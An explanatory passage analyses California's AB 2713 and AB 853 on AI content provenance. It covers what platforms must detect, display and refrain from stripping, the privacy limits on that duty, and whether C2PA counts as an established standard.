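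According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform must look for provenance data that is embedded in content, attached to it or "otherwise associated" with it. It must show users whether the data identifies the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a device such as a camera, and let them inspect the details. "Otherwise associated" might cover a record that a platform can recover through a watermark, which would make Adobe's durable credentials more useful, but the text is unclear on this.

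AB 2713 prohibits platforms from knowingly stripping data about the device or AI system from content that people upload, share or download, as far as this is technically feasible. The governor's office, apparently referring to this bill, announced a ban on "the deletion of a digital watermark". That wording is misleading because the bill protects provenance data and digital signatures rather than watermarks as such, and the prohibition applies to platforms, not to everyone who handles a file.

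The bill partly protects the people the World Privacy Forum was worried about. Apart from digital signatures, the ban on stripping covers only data that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, and platforms do not have to keep or display personal information. Personal information is harder to separate in practice, because a photographer's name and camera details may be in the same signed record, and deleting the name changes what she or her software signed. A platform would probably have to create a new signed record of its own to remove the name and keep the rest verifiable.

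The legislature also tried to prevent people from attaching genuine provenance data to fake content. The version passed in 2025, as quoted in ETO AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, let platforms satisfy the inspection duty by letting users download a copy of the content with its provenance data attached. Under AB 2713, a platform that chooses this option must provide the data in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content.

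Neither bill names C2PA. Platforms have to handle only data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from "an established standards-setting body". C2PA has a strong claim to fit that description. By January 2025 it had more than 200 members, and its steering committee included Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its specification was on a fast track to become an international standard, ISO 22144. A company could still dispute this by citing the World Privacy Forum's objection that C2PA's members write rules for their own products.

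Even if platforms complied fully, someone could easily get around the rule by posting a screenshot of a credentialed picture, because the screenshot would have no metadata to preserve. The platform could then show the picture's provenance only if a watermark or fingerprint led back to the original record.
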